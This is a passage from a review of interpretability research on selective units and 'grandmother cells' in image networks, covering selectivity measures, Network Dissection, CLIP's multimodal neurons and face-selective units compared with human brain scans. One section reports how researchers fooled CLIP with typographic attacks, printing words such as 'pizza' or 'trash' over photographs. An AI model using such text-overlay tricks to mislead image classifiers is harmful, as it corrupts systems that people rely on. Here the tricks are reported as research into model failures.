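Gale and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the measures, on AlexNet. They applied each measure to 233 filters in the fifth layer (conv5), 2,738 units in the sixth (fc6) and 2,239 in the seventh (fc7), using only the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look more selective than they are, because a monarch unit is likely to have responded weakly to the monarch butterflies that the network failed to recognise.

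No unit passed the strict localist test, even though 1,487 of the units in fc7, or two in three, scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, a score that suggests high selectivity. Only 14 units in that layer had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a monarch unit in fc7 with an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. At least one picture of something else therefore activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch pictures did.

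The measures agree poorly even on which units are more selective. The index correlates at 0.38 with precision and at 0.09 with recall at 95% precision. Among the 100 pictures that most activated the hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, at most 11 belonged to any one class, and for a unit in fc6 with an index of 0.93 the corresponding number was one.

A unit can have a high index without preferring one class, for two reasons. First, most units are silent for most pictures, so a unit's average response to the other classes is very low, and a moderate response to a few pictures can produce a high index. Second, the index is reported for whichever of the 1,000 classes scores best. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second best, whereas a preference for one class should produce a much larger gap. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws,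 but the most common class among the pictures that activated it most was orangutans.

Gale and colleagues also compared these scores with what their volunteers saw in the synthesised images. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, animal or place for 59.3% of output units, but for only 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. For those few hidden units, the volunteers mostly agreed on what they saw, but their answers matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% of the time in conv5 and 23% in fc6, against 95% for output units. They matched the class with the highest index even less often, at 19% in fc6 and zero in conv5. For one filter in conv5, the volunteers saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". "Dog" is surely closer to the truth. People's ability to recognise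 something in such images is clearly not a substitute for measuring recall and precision, though whether the images explain what a unit does is a separate question.

### The monarch unit and the 99% false alarms

The measures can give very different results for the same unit, as they do for the monarch unit in fc6, number 1199. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, so its precision is 0.98. Its index is 0.92. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the test set. The others are spread over the whole range of activation, with 72 at zero.

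The monarch unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, and at the threshold that produces this value Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of over 99%. This figure must be the share of pictures above the threshold that do not show monarchs, or 1 minus precision. The text of their results describes it this way, and the journal version labels it a "false alarm proportion". Their methods section, however, defines the false alarm rate as the proportion of pictures outside the class that are above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall cannot exceed 1, so the false-positive rate here is at most 0.18. Gale and colleagues also give a false alarm rate of 0.02 for the top 60 pictures, which is one picture in 60.

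Even on this reading, "over 99%" is slightly too high. At any threshold above zero, the unit misses at least the 72 monarch images that don't activate it, so its recall is at most 0.94 and its false-positive rate at most about 0.12. At those limits, there are about 88,000 false alarms and 1,169 hits, so 98.7% of the images above the threshold are false alarms. For the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, a similar calculation gives at most about 98%. The correction is small and does not affect the argument.

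How can a unit exclude at least 82% of the wrong pictures and still be wrong about 98 times out of 100? Monarchs make up only one in 581 of the pictures. If *p* is the share of pictures that belong to the class, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

With a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.12, the unit's precision is about 1.3% when one picture in 581 shows a monarch. If half the pictures showed monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would have a precision of about 89%. Because of this base-rate problem, the 99% figure depends on the test set as much as on the unit.

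The test is arguably unfair for that reason. The threshold with the highest informedness balances recall against the false-positive rate but ignores how many pictures are monarchs and how many are not, so it is poorly suited to making most detections correct. If the threshold is raised to the 60th picture, 59 of the 60 detections are correct. However, a grandmother cell is supposed to recognize its object even when that object is rare, and monarchs are much rarer outside ImageNet than one picture in 581. AlexNet as a whole can tell these pictures apart, since the test includes only those it classified correctly.

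The rarity seems fair, then, but reporting false alarms at only this threshold does not. Gale and colleagues themselves suggest a more reasonable standard for an "object detector", that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For monarchs, that means at least 621 hits and fewer false alarms than hits, which requires a false-positive rate below about 0.1%. They report no measure that tests this directly. Recall at 95% precision is low, so it is doubtful that many units would pass, but a few might.

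Rare classes are a problem for other measures too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures with two simple checks. Both started with the right concept for a unit and then corrupted its labels, one by deleting half of them at random and the other by adding as many wrong ones. A sound measure should give the corrupted concept a lower score. Only five did so reliably: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve (close to average precision), and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

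When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels, the share of top pictures that fit the concept did not fall for any unit. They call this measure "recall" rather than "precision" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. A rescaled form of informedness and the plain difference between class means both failed the check with deleted labels. The class selectivity index was not among the 18 measures tested, but it compares the same two means, so it should have the same weakness. They attribute most of the failures to rare concepts. When the concept applied to more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except the share of top pictures detected the added labels.

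All of these measures also depend on having the right labels. If the unidentified feature that unit 1199 responds to were, say, a pattern of orange and black, the unit could detect it perfectly and still not be a good detector of any ImageNet class. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) lists the same limitation for its own measure, since classes may be too coarse to reveal units that respond to textures or parts. Broden includes labels for textures and parts, but a filter that matches a concept missing from Broden will still score badly.

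### Four tests for face units

Researchers who look for face-selective units in networks usually borrow their measures from brain imaging, and these measures also give different results. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four of them on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The face selectivity index counts a unit as face-selective if its average response to faces is roughly twice its response to other things. The *d*′ measure ("d-prime") divides the difference between the two averages by the spread of the responses, so a unit with erratic responses scores lower. The other two are statistical tests, a rank-sum test and a set of *t*-tests, which count a unit as face-selective if its stronger response to faces is unlikely to be due to chance.

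Lado and Dobs applied the measures to single positions in the feature maps and to whole filters. For single positions, the face selectivity index marked up to 20% as face-selective, while the other measures marked at most 3%. This is probably because the index does not account for the spread of responses, so a faint and unreliable response can qualify if the ratio is high enough. For whole filters, *d*′ marked the most, up to 35%. A report of what share of a network is face-selective therefore needs to state which measure was used and whether it was applied to positions or filters.

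Lado and Dobs also ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by the effect of switching them off, and compared this ranking with each measure. The face selectivity index came closest, but its correlation with the ranking was only 0.29 in absolute value, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish 100 people using the activity of 96 filters chosen by each measure, and all four sets of filters did about equally well. Perhaps so many filters carry information about faces that almost any reasonable selection will do.

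### Diagnoses in a network for tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, devised a measure for a different kind of network. TabPFN makes predictions from tables of data, in this case the records of patients in a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes, from broad groups such as transport accidents down to single conditions. Knauer and Rodner calculated the mutual information between every unit and every code, and then two further quantities:

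surprisal = −log(share of units with at least as much information about the concept)

selectivity = surprisal for the concept / sum of the unit's surprisals for all concepts

Among TabPFN's 2,304 units, the one with the most information about a given code has a surprisal of log 2,304, or 7.74. Some unit always ranks first, even if it has little information about the code, so a high surprisal does not imply a strong response. Selectivity depends on the number of concepts. A unit with no preference scores about 0.05 for each concept when there are 20 concepts and 0.0002 when there are 5,000.

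The highest selectivity that Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations in a network predicting transfers to intensive care. They looked for the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks, and the result was statistically significant in two. They conclude that none of the units is a grandmother cell, which would need a selectivity near 1. Their 0.73 is not comparable with a class selectivity index of 0.73, because their measure is a share of a total, while the index compares two averages.

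Three months later, in *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced surprisal with the mutual information itself, scaled from 0 to 1, and tested significance by shuffling the labels. Fewer than 1% of the units were both significantly associated with a particular code and selective for it. The best units were now selective for codes such as circulatory disease and depression, whereas transport accidents had dominated before. Knauer and colleagues had also switched to a newer version of TabPFN and filtered out rare codes, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the measure.

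### Which measure answers which question

The monarch unit's scores show what each measure is good for.

| Question | Measure | Score of unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one threshold separate the class from everything else? | Strict localist test | No |
| How much of the class can the unit pick out without any mistakes? | Recall at perfect precision | At most 0.08 |
| If the unit responds very strongly, what is the picture likely to show? | Precision of the top 60 | 0.98 |
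| Is the average response higher for this class than for the rest? | Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| How well does the unit separate the class from the rest, however rare the class is? | Maximum informedness | 0.82 |

Mutual information is suited to measuring how much a unit reveals about the classes in general, and IoU to measuring whether a filter responds at the right place in a picture. Evidence that a unit is a detector of something should include at least its recall and precision at the same threshold, and how common the thing is in the test set. An F1 score or average precision combines precision and recall in one number.

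## Which selective units and filters have been found in image networks?

Image networks contain hidden units that respond mainly to faces, dogs, lamps, buses or Spider-Man. Researchers have reported such units since 2011, using tests that vary widely in strictness. The units they have examined closely tend to miss many examples of the object they respond to most, respond to other things, or both.

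### A face unit learned without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could develop a "grandmother neuron" for faces without being told which images contained faces. If it could, a baby might in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input and then reconstruct it, on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion connections, making it one of the largest of its time, and training took three days on 1,000 computers.

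Le and colleagues then tested each unit on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects from ImageNet. They tried 20 thresholds per unit and kept the one that separated faces from the other pictures most accurately. They ran similar tests for human bodies and cat faces.

| Accuracy | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
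| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 templates cut from training pictures | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

(The paper's figures for bodies and cats differ slightly from place to place.) The row for the untrained network is a control. Choosing the best of many units and thresholds inflates the score, but the untrained network's score was inflated in the same way and was still barely better than always answering "no". When Le and colleagues trained the network without the pictures in which a face-detection program found a face, the best unit's accuracy on faces dropped to 72.5%. The original unit still responded when they shifted a face, resized it or turned it in depth.

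Still, a face unit with 81.7% accuracy is far from a grandmother cell. It made about 6,800 mistakes, roughly half as many as always answering "no" would. If all of them were missed faces, the unit detected only 48% of the faces. If they were all false alarms, a third of its detections were wrong. The cat unit did worse, making about 72% as many mistakes as always answering "no" would.

### How many filters does it take to recognise a cat?

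In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) asked whether AlexNet contains grandmother cells. The pictures that activate a filter most strongly do not show how it responds to the rest of a class, so they ranked the filters by average precision.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested the 256 filters of the fifth layer on objects cropped from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 labelled classes. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that resembled a grandmother cell. For most of the others, the precision of even the best filters fell sharply at modest levels of recall.

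Agrawal and colleagues then counted how many filters it takes to recognise each class. They trained a linear classifier on all the filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three, five and so on. The table shows, for eight of the classes, how many filters were needed to reach 50% or 90% of the whole layer's performance.

| Class | Fifth layer, 50% | Fifth layer, 90% | Seventh layer, 50% | Seventh layer, 90% |
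|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 1 | 31 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 1 | 32 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 40 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 1 | 33 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 1 | 40 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 6 | 40 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 5 | 40 |

Half of full performance is easy to reach, especially for people, who are so common in this collection that even a filter responding at random would have a fairly high average precision. Reaching 90% took a median of 40 filters in the fifth layer. Many classes needed similar numbers in the seventh layer, where 40 units are only 1% of the 4,096. After further training on PASCAL pictures, a single seventh-layer unit was enough to reach 50% for 18 of the 20 classes, and two units were enough to reach 90% for people and cars, though sofas still needed 40.

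Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the code is mostly distributed, with a few filters that resemble grandmother cells. They also cite the small overlap between the 50 most useful filters for one class and the 50 most useful for another. This overlap does not by itself favor a distributed code, because a localist code would have little overlap too. But with 20 classes and only 256 filters, the average filter is among the top 50 for about four classes, which does support their conclusion.

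Most of the information useful for classifying images is in which units are active, rather than how strongly they respond. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, the mean average precision for classifying PASCAL pictures fell from 65.6% to 60.8% using the fifth layer, and from 74.1% to 73.7% using the seventh. About 28% of the responses in the fifth layer are above zero.

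### Object detectors in a network that learned scenes

We would expect a network trained to name objects to develop a dog filter. Zhou and colleagues looked for object filters in a network trained without object labels. It had the same design as AlexNet but learned from 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery".

To find out which objects the network relied on, researchers took pictures of scenes it classified correctly and deleted the objects one by one, each time removing the one whose loss harmed the classification least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom pictures, but a window was in only 21%. Bookcases were among the last objects left in 96% of bookstore pictures.

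They also measured which part of a picture each filter responds to by covering a small square of the picture, recording how much the activation changed, and repeating this at about 5,000 positions. For the fifth layer, this region averaged about 72 pixels across, although the network's wiring would allow 195. They showed these regions to the paid workers who named each filter's theme.

Of the 256 filters in the fifth layer, 141 detected objects, according to the workers' labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 may represent textures or parts, or may not have been fully trained. Fifteen filters detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. But each lamp filter preferred a particular type of lamp, so none is likely to respond to all lamps, as a grandmother cell for lamps would. The people filters differed in the size of the figures they detected or in what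 the figures were doing. The object-trained AlexNet had 15 filters for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs, but fewer object detectors overall than the scene network.

The number of filters the network had for an object was more closely related to how useful the object was for identifying scenes than to how common it was. In a set of 8,220 fully labelled pictures, the number of filters correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object.

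### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

It is impractical for people to label every filter in networks with thousands of filters per layer, so Bau and colleagues automated the labelling with Network Dissection. Their data set, Broden, merges five existing collections and covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, with some overlap between the categories. One point in a picture can have several labels, so a black spot on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

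Bau and colleagues name each filter after the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the places where the filter is most active, provided the overlap (intersection over union) exceeds 0.04. They then count the different concepts a layer detects, which they call its "unique detectors", so fifteen building filters would add only one to the count.

People also judged the filters of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The counts below come from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). They are counts of filters whose written descriptions the raters accepted, not of filters that passed the automatic test.

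| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filters | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable filters | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colour filters make up 63% of the interpretable filters in the first layer and 6% in the fifth, while object filters rise from 4% to 59%. The fifth layer has 114 object filters, fewer than the 141 in the earlier study, perhaps because the raters had discarded descriptions that did not fit.

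Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors, by the automatic count, than networks trained on ImageNet. Among designs, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, so deeper networks generally had more. Bau and colleagues also tested networks that had learned without human labels, from tasks such as reassembling a scrambled picture or predicting the sound that goes with it. These had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that networks develop the detectors their task requires.

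The number of detectors also depends on layer size. Tripling AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 filters produced many more unique detectors, although accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few more.

The concept a filter detects can change if the network learns a new task. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object network on scenes, 139 of the 256 filters in the fifth layer kept their concept. Among the others, one filter changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog filters switched to horses and cows. The old and new concepts often had similar shapes, textures or colours.

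### Are single units special?

Looking for selective units makes sense only if single units are a natural place to look. Researchers could instead study a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, called a direction. A single unit is a direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual units with random directions, which are random weighted sums of the units' activations. They found the pictures that gave the highest value for each. In AlexNet and in a network for handwritten digits, the pictures in each set seemed to share a meaningful theme. For example, one random direction in the digit network favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

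Bau and colleagues tested this idea by rotating the space. Suppose a layer has only two units, one with activation *b* for buses and one with activation *l* for lamps. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces them with two new units:

*u* = (*b* + *l*)/√2 and *v* = (*l* − *b*)/√2

Now *u* responds to both buses and lamps, and *v* is positive for lamps and negative for buses. The rotation loses no information, because *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *l* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network produces the same outputs as before.

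Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 filters in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as units. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the layers above the fifth, accuracy was almost the same with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

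These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top pictures per direction by eye, and acknowledged that this does not explain how a direction responds to other pictures. The top pictures for a random direction probably look alike because they share whichever features have the largest weights. Network Dissection instead uses the top 0.5% of positions across a whole data set, which includes many weaker responses. In an example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the top pictures for one random combination of filters consistently showed heads, but the combination overlapped less with the labelled heads across the data set than the best single filter did.

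Szegedy and colleagues are right that the information is in the whole space, since the rotated network performs just as well. But the original units match human concepts much better than random directions do. The size of the drop is less certain, because counting detectors can exaggerate a modest loss. For example, a filter with an overlap of 0.05 stops counting as a detector if a rotation lowers the overlap to 0.035. The remaining 20% also shows that some random directions match a concept by this test.

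### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and the word "pizza"

The image units most like the Jennifer Aniston neuron are in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit in that layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in an older network, InceptionV1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

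The Spider-Man unit also responds to real spiders and to other characters from the comics. A unit for Barack Obama also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama, and a Hitler unit responds to German food. There is no unit just for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for *Friends* responds to her. Similarly, a human neuron responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, but Goh and colleagues could search millions of pictures for other images that activated a unit.

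Goh and colleagues looked most closely at a Donald Trump unit, labelling about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. At lower activations, the unit responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, while pictures of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags made its value negative (before the ReLU rule sets negative values to zero). Goh and colleagues note that this kind of analysis measures a unit's precision but not its recall, because any Trump pictures it misses would be lost among the huge number of pictures with activations near zero.

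A similar analysis of a unit for part of Africa shows how misleading the top pictures can be. The unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium-strength responses, which are much more common, were mostly to people of African descent.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Another 18% were mixed, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. Some mixed units respond to things whose names look alike, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

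Goh and colleagues hesitate to call any of these units "grandmother neurons" because the units respond to so many associated things, and prefer to think of them as representing topics. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own, and Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found one in every version they examined. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspect that a direction or some more complex pattern represents the city.

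Small groups of units can carry a lot of information. A simple classifier that used an average of three units per ImageNet class put the right class among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time.

Because the same unit responds to a thing and to its written name, a handwritten word can make CLIP misclassify an image. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. When they printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 84% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, adding the word "trash" made CLIP classify 95% of them as waste containers, "shark" made it classify 62% as great white sharks, and dollar signs made it classify 36% as piggy banks. The text changed only about 7% or 8% of each picture. Without it, CLIP classified 74% of the pictures correctly.

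Goh and colleagues found the trash and piggy-bank attacks by looking for units that respond to text. One unit responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". They found other attacks, including "pizza", by trying ImageNet class names. Studying the units therefore helped them predict some of CLIP's mistakes. This does not prove that those units cause the mistakes, because the researchers changed the pictures rather than the units.

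### Units in vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together instead of relying on convolutional filters. Researchers now mostly label the units in these networks automatically. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses a CLIP-based method to label units in transformers with 12 layers of 768 units each. It analyses only units that closely match their labels, so its percentages don't describe the whole network.

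An AI model's label for a unit can depend heavily on how the pictures are presented. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit whose top pictures all showed rooms. Given only the pictures, an AI model described the unit as responding to "indoor settings or rooms", but when the pictures also showed where the unit was active, the model's description was "things related to lamps". The same study found some units that respond to many concepts and others that respond to one, including a unit that is active for both pictures and words about aeroplanes and airports.

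Two other studies from 2025 also compare units with directions, but they use features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of random directions. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to re-describe a layer's activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated 640 units and features per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were which. In a standard vision transformer, the features had higher average ratings than the units in every layer.

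*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead scores units and features automatically by the similarity of the pictures that activate them. When 71 people compared pairs of picture sets, their majority choice of the more consistent set agreed with the score 79% of the time. Both sets of human judgements concern the pictures that cause the strongest responses, so they have the same weakness as the comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. They still suggest that single units are easier to interpret than random directions, and that a deliberate search can find directions that are easier still.

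## Do face-, place- and word-selective units work like those of the brain?

Researchers named the filters for dogs, lamps and buses after seeing what activated them. Brain-imaging researchers usually choose a category first, then search for tissue that prefers it. The same search in trained image networks reliably finds units that prefer faces, bodies, scenes or words. Switching off all the face units makes a network much worse at recognising some things and hardly affects others, which resembles the effect of some brain injuries. But the units' responses to individual photographs match those of a human brain much less closely than another human brain's responses do.

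### The localiser test

A functional localiser is a brain scan in which a volunteer looks at pictures from a few categories, such as faces, bodies, scenes, written words and scrambled pictures. Researchers use it to find brain regions that respond more to one category than to the others. The best known of these regions are the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area, the parahippocampal place area (which responds most to scenes) and the visual word form area.

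To apply the test to a network, researchers show it the same kinds of pictures and keep each unit whose activation is significantly higher for one category than for every other. The scrambled pictures help exclude units that respond only to edges or textures. Since a few of the thousands of units may respond most to faces by chance, researchers then check the chosen units on new pictures.

A unit can pass the test without being selective for any training class. ImageNet has no class for human faces, yet networks trained on it contain units that pass the test for faces. The test also compares a category with only a few others, whereas an ImageNet class has 999 alternatives. It measures whether a difference between averages is reliable, not how large it is.

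A modest preference can therefore pass even a very strict statistical test. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, counted a unit as face-selective only if a *t*-test of faces against each other category gave *t* > 7, which chance would produce about seven times in a trillion. But they used 288 pictures for most categories, so a *t* of 7 corresponds to a difference of 7 × √(2/288), or about 0.58 standard deviations. If the responses to faces and scenes follow bell curves of equal width, the weakest qualifying unit responds more to a random face than to a random scene only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for a grandmother cell. Lado and Dobs found that other criteria give very different counts of face units.

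### Are labels or training necessary?

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained to recognise objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained on faces were poor at recognising objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for them. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages were shared and the final ones were dedicated to faces. It quotes Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, as saying, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." Networks trained on objects together with food or cars showed less separation, according to a talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide.

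Those networks were trained to recognise faces, among other tasks, but *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) showed that a network can develop category-selective units without any labels. The study trained an AlexNet on ImageNet pictures with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method in which the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In the layer fc6, 35.7% of the units passed a localiser test for faces, bodies, scenes or words. The test used grey pictures, but the units remained selective for the same categories on a second set in colour, with 80 pictures per category.

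Studies disagree about whether face selectivity requires training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave 100 AlexNets random weights and showed them grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the fifth layer. About 250 of these responded significantly more to faces, when chance would produce at most about 22. A simple classifier using only these face units could detect faces nearly as well as one using the whole layer. The paper concluded that face selectivity can arise without training, but two later studies came to the opposite conclusion.

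| | Untrained networks | Criterion | Selective units found | Result with new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 100 AlexNets | *p* < 0.001, uncorrected | About 0.6% of the fifth layer, for faces | Units still preferred faces |
| Prince and colleagues | AlexNet | *p* < 0.05, corrected for the number of tests | 14.6% of fc6, for any of four categories | Preferences did not carry over |
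| Dipani and Ratan Murty | 20 networks of four designs | *t* > 7, then *t* > 3 | No network met the first criterion across faces, bodies and scenes; some units met the second | Preferences did not carry over consistently |

The disagreement about whether such units exist comes mostly from different thresholds. The selective units in Prince's untrained network had an average *t* of 6.6, just below the threshold of 7 that Dipani and Ratan Murty used, while those in the trained network averaged 13.4.

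The results with new pictures are harder to reconcile. Baek and colleagues tested their units on new sets of faces, whereas the other two studies used new pictures of every category. A unit that responds to a rough layout of light and dark might still prefer new faces to the old objects, but lose its preference when the objects and backgrounds change too. Some of Baek's results fit this explanation. The face units responded less to scrambled faces, so their response depends on how the parts are arranged. But in the networks they examined more closely, Baek and colleagues found 772 units that preferred horns and only 465 that preferred faces. They also found units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with generally more units for classes that have a simple, distinctive shape.

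Random wiring probably produces weak preferences for some shapes, and training makes them reliable but does not always strengthen them. In Baek's networks, face units became less selective after training on ordinary ImageNet, and more selective only when the researchers added pictures of faces.

### Switching the units off and on

Prince and colleagues also tested whether their self-supervised network used its category-selective units. They first trained a classifier to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the network's last hidden layer. The right class was among its top five predictions 61.5% of the time. They then set the face units in every layer to zero and measured the loss for each class, and did the same for the body, scene and word units.

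Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten classes it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Removing the same number of random units did not produce this pattern. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of pictures and measured the loss on another, so the large drop isn't just a result of picking the worst cases.

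The classes most affected by losing the face units were mainly breeds of dog, along with objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. "Face unit" is therefore a rather narrow name, since the network uses these units to recognise dogs such as terriers. Losing the body units affected animals and clothing, and losing the scene units affected places and large objects. Without the word units, the network had trouble with padlocks, wallets and dust jackets, but also with insects. In general, the more a class normally activated a group of units, the more its accuracy fell without them, with an average correlation of −0.57.

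These were large lesions through many layers, so they are evidence about whole groups of units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) used a more targeted intervention on Topo-Omni, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an AI model that takes pictures, sound and text. The researchers assigned each unit a place on an imaginary sheet and trained the model further so that neighbouring units would respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in the brain. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part that processes pictures, the model almost completely stopped identifying faces but could still identify most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units selective for those other categories hardly affected its ability to identify faces.

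Artificially activating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every picture. Activating the body, scene or object units had much weaker effects. Later stages of the model clearly act on the face units' signal, so these units are unlike the indicator lamp that Thomas and French describe. AlKhamissi and colleagues call the face units necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. Activating them was sufficient to make the model report a face, but an artificially strong signal may have effects that the units' normal activity does not.

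### Comparing responses to the same photographs

A network could have and depend on face units that respond to pictures differently from the brain's face area. To compare the two, researchers have used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of detailed brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. All eight saw 515 of these photographs three times.

Prince and colleagues tried to predict the response of each small piece of a category-selective region from the network units that prefer the same category. They used a weighted sum of the units' activations, in which no weight could be negative and most had to be close to zero. They fitted the weights on 1,000 other photographs and then predicted responses to the 515. The correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.58 for part of the fusiform face area, 0.69 for the place area, 0.48 for the body area and 0.28 for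 part of the word area. An AlexNet trained only to recognise 3,372 people did worse on the same part of the face area, with a correlation of 0.32.

Dipani and Ratan Murty made their main comparison without such fitting. They took 35 trained networks, all of which had category-selective units, and averaged the activations of each group of units, such as the face units, for each of the 515 photographs. They then compared these averages with the average response of the matching brain region. According to their conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (2026), the median correlation was 0.56 between networks and people, and 0.71 between one person and another. They also compared patterns of activity, by calculating how differently each region or group of units responds to every pair of photographs and checking whether the same pairs get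 very different responses in both. On this measure, the median was 0.21 between networks and people, and 0.47 between one person and another.

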